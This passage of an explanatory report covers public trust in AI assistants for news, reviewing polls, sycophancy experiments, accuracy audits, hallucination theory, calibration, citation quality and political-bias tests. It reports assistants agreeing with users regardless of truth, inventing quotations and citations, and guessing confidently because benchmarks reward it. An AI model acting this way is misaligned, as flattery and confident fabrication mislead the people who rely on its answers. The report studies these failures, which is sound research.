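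Survey answers about trust in AI for news depend heavily on how the question is worded. AP-NORC asked how much people trust 15 sources for information about the government, and chatbots came last, with 7% trusting them a great deal or quite a bit. Public television and radio came first, with 27%. But when it asked how often various things are based on fact, 16% said "always" or "often" about AI chatbot results, almost the same as the 18% who said so about media reporting. And 46% expect AI to make complicated information easier to understand.

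We can't tell from either kind of trust whether a person will accept a particular answer. The patient who asks an assistant about ibuprofen may have a low opinion of AI in general and still take the tablet. Only 20% of Americans told AP-NORC that they find it easy to verify AI-generated information, which means many users have to accept or reject an answer without checking it. Polls can't easily measure these decisions, but experiments can measure them better.

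### How many people click through to the sources

Assistants that search the web usually link to the pages they used, and journalists often say that only 4% of users follow the links. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, for example, reports that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news while only 4% regularly click through to original sources. These figures make it sound as if many users trust AI-generated news without checking it.

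According to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 9% of people surveyed in 27 countries and territories get news from chatbots. Of these users, 42% say they always or often click through, compared with 44% of people who get news from search engines and 36% of those who get it from social media. The chatbot users who say this make up only about 4% of everyone surveyed because so few people get news from chatbots. The three groups differ in other ways, but chatbot users don't look unusually careless.

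The corrected figure is probably too high, because people tend to overstate how often they check things. Pew tracked the browsing of about 900 Americans in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside Google's AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. This isn't directly comparable with the 42% figure, because Pew studied search summaries rather than chatbots and measured a share of visits rather than of people, but the gap is large.

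Chatbot users who click through to a story are more likely than users of search or social media to say they want to verify it or learn about its source. This is sensible, but it helps other people less than checking Wikipedia does, because catching a chatbot misquoting a newspaper doesn't correct the answers other people get.

### What wins people over

Most of the reasons people give for using chatbots are about convenience. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 42% of those who use them for news wanted more depth or explanation, 39% said chatbots were faster than other sources, and 35% liked being able to get an answer to any question. The most common use, also at 42%, was asking follow-up questions.

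People may also be less alert to errors when information comes through conversation. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl and colleagues (2024) presented the same information as a chatbot's text, a voice assistant's speech or a static encyclopedia entry. Some of it was wrong, and people were better at spotting the errors in the encyclopedia entry. The result held whether or not the three versions carried the names ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia, so Wikipedia's reputation for mistakes can't explain it.

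Goldman's warning about smooth experts seems to apply to AI assistants too, since confident wording and longer answers also make people trust them more. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine hedged in the first person, people had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often, and got more of the questions right. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra words did not make it more accurate.

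Links to sources let users check an answer, but they seem to raise trust even among users who don't open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding and colleagues found that citations raised people's trust in an answer even when the citations were random. People who opened the citations trusted the answers less, though they may have been more suspicious to begin with.

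People may also trust a machine because it seems to have no agenda. Psychologists call this the machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that computers are more neutral or more secure than humans. In an experiment by Sundar and Kim (2019), people booking a flight were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one, especially if they already held this belief. The evidence on news is less consistent. Toff and Simon's *Or they could just not use it?* reviews studies of how people feel about algorithms choosing their news, one of which found general scepticism about all selection, whether by humans or machines. An assistant's lack of an agenda is only apparent, since a company wrote its system prompt and chose its training.

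### Agreement

Assistants tend to agree with people, partly because companies train them on ratings from people who like being agreed with. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives the example of a user who suspects that movies are getting longer and asks an assistant whether they are. The assistant is likely to say the user is right, whether the user suspects movies are getting longer or shorter.

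In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with an assistant that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. People rated the agreeable assistant's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again. Those who talked to it also became more convinced they had been right and less willing to make amends. Many participants in the paper's experiments described the agreeable assistants as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

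The comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because the alternative was an assistant that told people off. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because they had found that people took neutral replies as mild approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) partly fills this gap with a study in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than anyone else to say it gave the most useful advice.

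The studies conflict on whether people notice the flattery. In the choice experiment, people who picked the challenging assistant were more likely to call their choice the most objective of the three. But *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that people viewed sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Conversations with the sycophantic chatbots also made people's attitudes more extreme. The results may differ because people in the choice experiment had just tried all three assistants, which hardly anyone does in ordinary life. Rathje and colleagues' finding looks like the reverse of the hostile media effect, in which partisans see bias in balanced reports. They may also miss the bias in a chatbot that takes their side.

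More recently, Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used system prompts to create three variants of an assistant and compared them with its default version. One prompt told the model to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and the other two told it to be mildly or strongly agreeable. The default version got no such instructions. Naveed and Fain first ran standard tests on all four versions, including one in which a simulated user kept pressing the model to abandon its answers.

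| Version of the assistant | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Default | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly agreeable | 89.5% | 8.7% |

About 400 people then used one of the versions, either to discuss policies such as a four-day working week or to get feedback on emails they had written. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the default. The agreeable versions did no better than the default, perhaps because the default was already as agreeable as most people want. But each study had only about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a modest difference.

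In these experiments, people gave lower ratings to the assistant that deserved more trust. They couldn't know how it did on the tests, and an assistant's disagreement with them about a four-day week is poor evidence that it is accurate. A company that judges its assistant by such ratings still has a reason to make it less reliable.

Warning people that an assistant is sycophantic can lower their stated trust in it, but doesn't seem to protect them from its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic assistant about a personal conflict. Some saw a banner saying that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered people's trust in the assistant and made it seem a little less objective, but it made no reliable difference to how right they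 felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

### Advice from machines and advice from people

Experiments from before ChatGPT gave conflicting answers about whether people prefer human or machine advice. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people who had not seen the adviser make mistakes followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, for example when estimating a stranger's weight from a photograph. Professionals who made forecasts for a living relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did,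 and were less accurate as a result.

The two results are compatible if people start with high expectations of machines on numerical questions and lose trust when they see errors. Someone who uses an assistant every day is bound to see some. But many of its mistakes go unnoticed, so users may remain more like the trusting people in the second study than the assistant's record justifies.

People say they prefer a human's advice on personal questions. In another of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 801 people read AI-written advice about a quarrel, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written it. Those people rated the advice higher and trusted its author more. The gap was widest for moral trust, meaning belief in the adviser's integrity, at about one point on a seven-point scale. But advice that people believed came from AI changed their view of the quarrel just as much,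 so anyone predicting its influence from these ratings would have guessed too low.

### The penalty for a label saying "AI"

News organisations that tell readers they used AI lose a little trust. Toff and Simon showed each of 1,483 Americans one of three AI-written news stories, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of world leaders or the investigation of Hunter Biden. They attributed the stories to an invented outlet, and gave some of them a label disclosing the use of AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, average trust in the outlet was 5.9 without the label and 5.5 with it. People rated the story as equally accurate and fair with or without the label. Listing the story's sources largely removed the loss of trust.

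The AI label reduced trust most among people who trusted the news most and knew most about how journalists work. It had no effect on people who didn't trust the news at all, so there was no sign that they considered AI better than reporters. More than 80% of the participants wanted outlets to disclose their use of AI, but an editor who does so may lose readers' trust by being honest, much like one who prints a correction. The stories date from 2023, however, and readers may mind the use of AI more or less when they know the newspaper.

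People's predictions suggest a bigger loss of trust. In Gallup's May 2026 survey, 39% said that the use of AI in a news report would reduce their trust in it. People under 50 were more likely to say this than older people (43% versus 34%), although they rely on AI for news more.

An AI label matters less in a chat window than on a news story. One of the banners that Ibrahim and colleagues tested said only that the chatbot was AI and not human, and it had no detectable effect on anything they measured. Presumably the participants already knew that, whereas readers of a news story expect a human reporter.

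### Differences by party

Americans' trust in AI does not yet divide by party the way their trust in the news does. In the Pew survey, 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used chatbots. Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of voters in which about 39% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said they trust AI for information on politics and current events. That gap is barely larger than sampling error would produce, and far smaller than the 28-point gap between the parties in trust in the news in September. It is also in the opposite direction, since Republicans trust AI slightly more than Democrats do but trust the news less.

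Democrats and Republicans have started to diverge in their views of AI companies. Gottfried and colleagues found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lack confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, whereas the parties hardly differed two years earlier. Over the same period, doubts about the government's ability to regulate AI grew by 20 points among Democrats and shrank by nine among Republicans. Good Morning America suggests that the change of president may explain the shift on regulation. It could also explain the shift on companies if Democrats now see the industry as close to the administration, but neither poll included a question about that.

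## Accuracy and honest uncertainty in AI answers

AI assistants get most everyday factual questions right, but their error rate varies too much by topic for a single figure to show whether to rely on them. People trust an assistant more when it writes fluently and agrees with them, though neither makes its answers more accurate. Whether it deserves trust depends on how often it is right and whether it expresses doubt when it is likely to be wrong.

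### How journalists rated AI answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest tests of how assistants handle the news. It comes from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. They took the questions from real searches by their audiences, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" and "Who is the Pope?". Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced each one.

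The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common fault, in 31%, was that the assistant gave no source or gave one that didn't support the claim. In 20%, the facts or quotations were wrong enough to mislead a reader, and 14% left out context that a non-expert would need. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of bad sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. All four had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, from 18% to 22% of answers.

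Many of the inaccuracies were out-of-date facts. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. Other answers misread up-to-date sources. Gemini stated that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items", but according to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were meant to punish the two countries for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. Perplexity apparently invented a quotation from Birmingham City Council about a refuse collectors' strike.

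The broadcasters had an interest in the result, since assistants compete with them for audiences. Their journalists also knew that every answer came from AI. The researchers told each assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Ordinary users rarely ask for this, and it may have led to some of the false attributions. The test was lenient in other ways. Broadcasters that normally block assistants from reading their websites lifted the blocks, and nobody chose questions to trip the assistants up.

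The results are also old. BBC journalists found significant problems in 51% of answers in their first such test, and in 37% of the answers they rated six months later for the larger 2025 study. AI companies have released many new models since then. The EBU hoped to repeat the study regularly, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures in July 2026.

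### Are newspapers more accurate?

The EBU and the BBC did not measure how often their own journalists make mistakes. Scott Maier found that people named in newspapers' local news and feature stories reported errors in 61% of the stories. Comparing this with the 45% for AI answers would be misleading, because the 45% includes answers with correct facts but poor sources.

According to the counts in the EBU and BBC's appendix, the journalists found significant factual inaccuracies in 17% of the AI answers and minor ones in another 31%, not counting misquotations, which they rated separately. About 48% of the answers therefore contained a factual inaccuracy of some kind, compared with 61% of newspaper stories.

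That makes the assistants look slightly better than the newspapers, but the comparison is very rough. Newspaper stories are usually longer, so they have more room for mistakes. People named in a story know details that an outside journalist couldn't check, and they may call a passage wrong because it made them look bad. Maier studied local stories in American papers some twenty years ago, whereas the assistants answered questions about world news that thousands of outlets had covered.

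The broadcasters' report calls errors by media organisations "occasional" and credits the organisations with "robust processes" for correcting them. Maier's research doesn't support either claim, at least for American newspapers, which made frequent errors and corrected very few of them. A fairer test would mix the broadcasters' own stories with AI answers of similar length and have journalists rate them without knowing which were which.

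People checking a rumour would often use a search engine if they didn't ask an assistant. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Thirty questions are too few to rank the products, but the results cast some doubt on the advice to "just search for it".

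### Why models state falsehoods

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

A language model can learn to spell from general patterns in text, but birthdays are hard because nothing about a person's name predicts the day they were born. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, while a private person's may appear once, in an obituary, or not at all.

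Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on errors of this kind for models that have finished only the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, such a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's idea that when many items in a sample appear only once, there must be many more that the sample missed.

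The general proof compares producing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods. Someone sorts the pile by calling a statement true whenever the model is likely enough to produce it. Leaving out some small correction terms, Kalai and colleagues show that

error rate in producing statements ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting them.

If a model makes mistakes on 10% of statements when sorting true from false, it will produce falsehoods at least about 20% of the time. For birthdays it has never seen, its sorting is wrong half the time, so nearly every birthday it produces will be wrong, as expected from picking one date out of 365.

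Hallucinations are avoidable in a finished product, though people often claim they're inevitable. A program that looked answers up in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Companies could use the later stages of training to move their models toward this behavior. Kalai and colleagues think companies mostly don't because of how the industry scores its tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

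Suppose a model is 20% confident of an answer. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so the model should guess. If a wrong answer instead costs three points, guessing earns

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = 0.2 − 2.4 = −2.2,

and "I don't know" is much the better choice. To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of t, a test should deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A three-point penalty corresponds to 75% confidence. (The paper's text gives two points for 75%, but its own formula gives three.) Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state such a penalty in their instructions. This would give models a similar incentive to the one Brier's score gives weather forecasters, who do best by announcing what they really believe.

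The explanation is convincing but incomplete. Most of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, and it puts much of the blame on tests that the whole industry uses. A company can train its assistant to admit ignorance even if that lowers its test scores, though it may have commercial reasons not to, since users like confident answers. Better scoring also wouldn't fix every fault that the journalists found. When an assistant relies on an old web page and names a dead pope as the current one, the fault is a failure to notice that the page is out of date, rather than a lack of information.

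### Whether current models admit ignorance

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures both how much a model knows and how often it guesses. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Claude Fable 5.2 first for factual knowledge and GPT-6.2 Astra second. In results from early November, before GPT-6.2 came out, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly (Voss, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, 2026).

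Voss takes this to mean that the model hallucinates 4.2% of the time, which is probably a misreading. When Artificial Analysis introduced the benchmark in 2025, it defined the rate as wrong answers divided by all the questions a model failed to get right. By that definition, a model with a 4.2% rate that got 45 out of 100 questions right would give only about two wrong answers and would mostly decline the other 53. About 95% of the answers it gave would be right, so they would deserve a good deal of trust, though the model would frustrate anyone who wanted an answer to every question.

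Companies have more reason to build such models if rankings reward them. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in its overall index of model ability, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for not hallucinating. If the 2025 definition still applies, this discourages wild guesses. Suppose a model gets 50 questions out of 100 right and declines the rest. If it guesses at one more and is right, its accuracy rises by one percentage point, adding 0.1 to its index score. If it is wrong, one of its 50 misses becomes a hallucination, so its hallucination rate rises by two points and its index score falls by 0.1. Guessing therefore raises this model's expected score only when it is more than 50% confident. This is a step towards what Kalai and colleagues proposed, although it affects only a small part of the index.

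### Calibration, and whether users understand doubt

The table compares two invented assistants. One is well calibrated, so its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and the other is overconfident.

| Stated confidence | Correct answers, well-calibrated assistant | Correct answers, overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 62% |
| 95% | 95% | 75% |

If an assistant is right only 75% of the time when it says it is "95% sure", a patient who gets such an answer about ibuprofen faces a one-in-four chance that it is wrong. Besides being calibrated, an assistant has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. An assistant that gets 70% of questions right and always claims to be 70% sure is perfectly calibrated, but its users can't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

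Some of the training that turns a language model into a product can damage its calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint two charts that OpenAI made for GPT-4, a 2023 model. After the first stage of training, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice options closely matched how often those options were right. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, in which a company rewards the answers it prefers.

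For current models, AA-Omniscience provides indirect evidence about how well they judge their own uncertainty. A model with a very low hallucination rate must be fairly good at separating what it knows from what it doesn't, or it would give more wrong answers. But the benchmark records only whether a model declines to answer, so it can't show whether a model that says it is "80% sure" is right 80% of the time.

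Even well-calibrated doubt helps only if the assistant expresses it and users understand it. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person doubt made people more careful, but impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how accurate a model's answers were when they saw its usual explanations. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people were better at judging which answers were right. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about their reliability that users didn't get from their ordinary answers.

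In the EBU and BBC's study, the assistants seldom expressed doubt. They refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, and a BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled gaps with explanation where a good reporter would have admitted that nobody knew. A confident error can also make users doubt something they correctly believe. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station after planning to stay for eight days, but when asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called the idea a misconception and suggested it might have come from science fiction films.

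### When citations help

Users could compensate for an assistant's overconfidence by checking its sources, but a citation protects them only if someone opens the linked page and the page supports the claim.

In early 2026, Oumi, a company that builds software for detecting hallucinations, tested Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) at the request of the *New York Times*. Oumi used SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of just over 4,000 factual questions. About 91% of the overviews contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the sources they cited. The sources supported 67% of the individual claims in the overviews.

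When Google switched its AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, their accuracy rose but their citations got worse. The share of correct answers that the cited sources didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, which made correct answers harder to check.

Oumi's figures may exaggerate the problem. Oumi calls every unsupported claim a hallucination, although many of those claims may be true. It also compared the overviews only with the passages Google linked to, and the support may have been elsewhere on the page. AI models made the judgments, and people checked a small sample of them. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. That objection weakens the accuracy figure more than the citation figures, because a link should support the claim next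 to it whatever the question was.

Oumi's result also fits other findings about news. The journalists in the EBU and BBC's study complained about sourcing more than anything else. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines in 2025 and judged all of them bad at citing news.

Few people will check an answer thoroughly. Some of the journalists reported that working through a single answer could take several hours. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links at all. Even lawyers, who have a professional duty to check their citations, often don't. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one, the lawyers cited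 15 cases that didn't exist, and the penalty was more than $110,000.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

An assistant can be far more useful than another with the same average accuracy if its mistakes are easier to predict. Suppose two assistants each answer 900 out of 1,000 questions correctly. The first gets all 100 questions about recent events wrong, while the second makes its 100 mistakes at random. Someone who knows the first assistant's weakness can check those 100 answers and rely on the rest. A user of the second would have to check all 1,000 answers to be equally safe.

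In the EBU and BBC's study, assistants were better at simple, stable facts than at fast-moving stories or questions that mix fact with opinion. When asked how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, 9% of answers had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 47% for the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar and 48% for whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Users could learn this pattern and be more careful with breaking news.

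But the rule fails for some questions that look simple. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. By late October, the researchers had analysed 151,872 answers to common voter questions (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). Across all the questions, 5.1% of answers contained errors, according to *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated comparison of news coverage.

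The error rate was much higher for questions about how to vote. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that 13.9% of those answers were inaccurate or out of date. In 5.9%, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day, for example. A registration deadline is a simple fact with an official source, and a voter who had heard that assistants are right 95% of the time would probably not think to check it.

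Accuracy also varied widely between assistants. Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting questions one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Claude Fable 5.2 came first for factual knowledge on AA-Omniscience a few weeks later, but the researchers had collected the voting answers before that model came out. The two tests also measure different abilities, since a model that knows a great deal can still pick up last year's deadline from an old web page.

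Average accuracy is also a poor measure of faults other than factual errors. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes audits in which chatbots got their facts right but failed on context and judgement, which made conspiracy theories seem more respectable.

A voter can't run a study of 150,000 answers, and personal experience is a poor substitute. Gardner reports significant gaps between answers in English and Spanish, so someone who has checked an assistant's English answers about registration deadlines can't vouch for it to a neighbour who asks in Spanish.

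## Political even-handedness in AI answers

An AI assistant can get every fact right and still favour one side through what it emphasises, the words it chooses and the requests it refuses. Like newspaper editors in the 1920s, its developers can't openly take sides if they want to keep both Republicans and Democrats as customers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says that ChatGPT works as a tool for exploring ideas only if people trust it to be objective. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says the company wants Claude "to be seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum".

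Earning a reputation for even-handedness is in one way harder for AI developers than it was for newspapers. A newspaper's readers all saw the same story, so a Democrat could see how it treated a Republican and complain. An assistant answers each user privately, and often the question already takes a side. Someone who gets a half-hearted argument for gun control can't check whether another user got a stronger one against it.

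### Four things people mean by neutrality

People who want a neutral assistant may want it to withhold opinions, give each side equal space, apply the same standards to each side, or follow the evidence. These goals often conflict. The table shows how each applies to a question about values and a question about facts.

| Meaning of neutrality | Should a state abolish the death penalty? | Are humans the main cause of recent global warming? |
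|---|---|---|
| Declining to give opinions | Explains the debate but gives no verdict | Says yes, unless the company treats the answer as a political opinion |
| Equal space | Gives each side a paragraph | Gives climate scientists a paragraph and people who reject their findings another |
| The same standards | Tests both sides' factual claims equally hard, and writes an equally good speech for either | Tests both sides' evidence equally hard, and reports that only one side's holds up |
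| Following the evidence | Reports research on costs and wrongful convictions, which can't settle whether a state may kill | Says yes |

An assistant can nearly meet all four standards of even-handedness on the death penalty. It can keep its verdict to itself, give each side a paragraph, and check the claims in both. It can also follow the evidence without having to take a side, because the evidence doesn't fully settle the question.

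An AI assistant that gives equal space to both sides on global warming creates a false balance. A policy of not giving opinions doesn't help until someone decides whether "humans are the main cause" is an opinion. Applying the same standards to both sides should produce an unequal result, which isn't bias, because the evidence for one side is stronger.

Many political questions are partly about facts and partly about values. Whether to raise tariffs depends partly on what tariffs do to prices, which economists can study, and partly on how much a country should pay to protect certain jobs. A fair answer would include the evidence on prices even if it favours one party, and leave the user to judge the trade-off.

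### Why political quizzes mislead

Researchers have often measured a model's politics by giving it a quiz designed for people. A popular one, the Political Compass, asks people whether they agree with a list of statements, then places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight freely available models on this quiz in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details. On average, most of the models landed on the libertarian left, but changing the instructions, language or answer format moved the results significantly, so the result of a single run depends on the researcher's choices as well as the model.

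Political quizzes force a model to choose between "agree" and "disagree", which ordinary users rarely ask it to do. Its choices may differ from what it tells a voter who asks how tariffs work. When researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots for Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, researchers also had models do other tasks while playing political roles. The roles affected the models' work, but a role's position on the political compass did not predict the effect.

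Even a reliable quiz would measure opinions rather than unfairness. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who hates cats. If that person dislikes all animals equally, they aren't biased against cats. Similarly, a judge may have strong political views and still treat both parties to a case alike.

The middle of a quiz is not a neutral point either, because it depends on the country. *Researchers* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) avoided American questions and asked several leading models to take positions on statements from Danish candidate tests, which help voters find candidates they agree with. It concluded that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice. The test suits political advice better than most other uses of chatbots, since someone who asks a chatbot how to vote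 is asking it to take positions.

### Slant as users see it

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had 10,007 Americans judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), the participants made 180,126 assessments and saw nearly all the models as leaning significantly to the left. One widely used model seemed to them to lean left on 24 of the 30 topics. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that participants saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the questions. In Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), the researchers add that participants saw Google's models as the most neutral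 and OpenAI's as the most slanted.

Many Democrats agreed that the answers favoured their own side. The hostile media effect would lead them to see a slant against their side, so this result is harder to dismiss than the usual partisan complaint. The companies' reputations can't explain the result either, since participants didn't know which model had written the answers.

Still, people can mistake an accurate but unwelcome fact for slant. Westwood and his co-authors doubt that this explains their results, because their questions mostly concerned trade-offs between values and because members of both parties saw the slant. That reasoning is reasonable for their 30 questions, but it would not apply if a company used the same method to judge answers to factual questions, such as those about vaccines.

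Westwood and his co-authors also told the models to take a neutral stance. The models then expressed more ambivalence, people saw their answers as more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. The added ambivalence probably improves answers about the death penalty, but not answers about global warming.

### The companies' own tests

For its October 2025 evaluation, OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each, from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". One charged conservative version claims that the country "is being invaded" and asks why the military isn't making the border safer. A model then graded each answer for five faults:

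- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the assistant's own
- covering only one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to discuss politics without good reason

Bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o and o3, scored 0.107 and 0.138, and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and more on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal questions reduced their objectivity more than charged conservative questions did.

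OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias. That is a share of all answers, including recipes and computer code, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a hundred concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean that 1% of the political answers were biased.

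OpenAI's GPT-5 model graded the answers against the company's own standard. The evaluation also left out web search, although many users rely on it for political news and choosing sources is one of the easiest ways to slant an answer.

A month later Anthropic published a test that gives models pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and one for an essay defending the Republicans'. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score for even-handedness. The test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

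Anthropic's test comes closer than OpenAI's to measuring whether a model applies the same standards to each side, because the grader sees the responses given to both sides. Anthropic also published the prompts and grading instructions, so others can repeat the test. But the comparison between companies was uneven, because Claude ran with a system prompt instructing it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. This could account for some of Claude's lead over GPT-5.

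Anthropic separately counted how often a model acknowledged the other side's arguments. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of answers and Llama 4 in 31%. Gemini came first for even-handedness but was not among the four highest on this measure. A model can serve both sides equally well by writing each a strong one-sided essay, so a company could truthfully call its assistant the most neutral by one measure and leave out the other.

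Both companies relied on AI graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual judgements about even-handedness, whereas human graders agreed on only 85% in a similar exercise. High agreement doesn't show that the judgements are accurate, though, since models may make the same mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Labelling articles differs from comparing two essays, but these results are a reason to check AI graders' judgements against those of people from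 both parties.

### Tests of 2026 models

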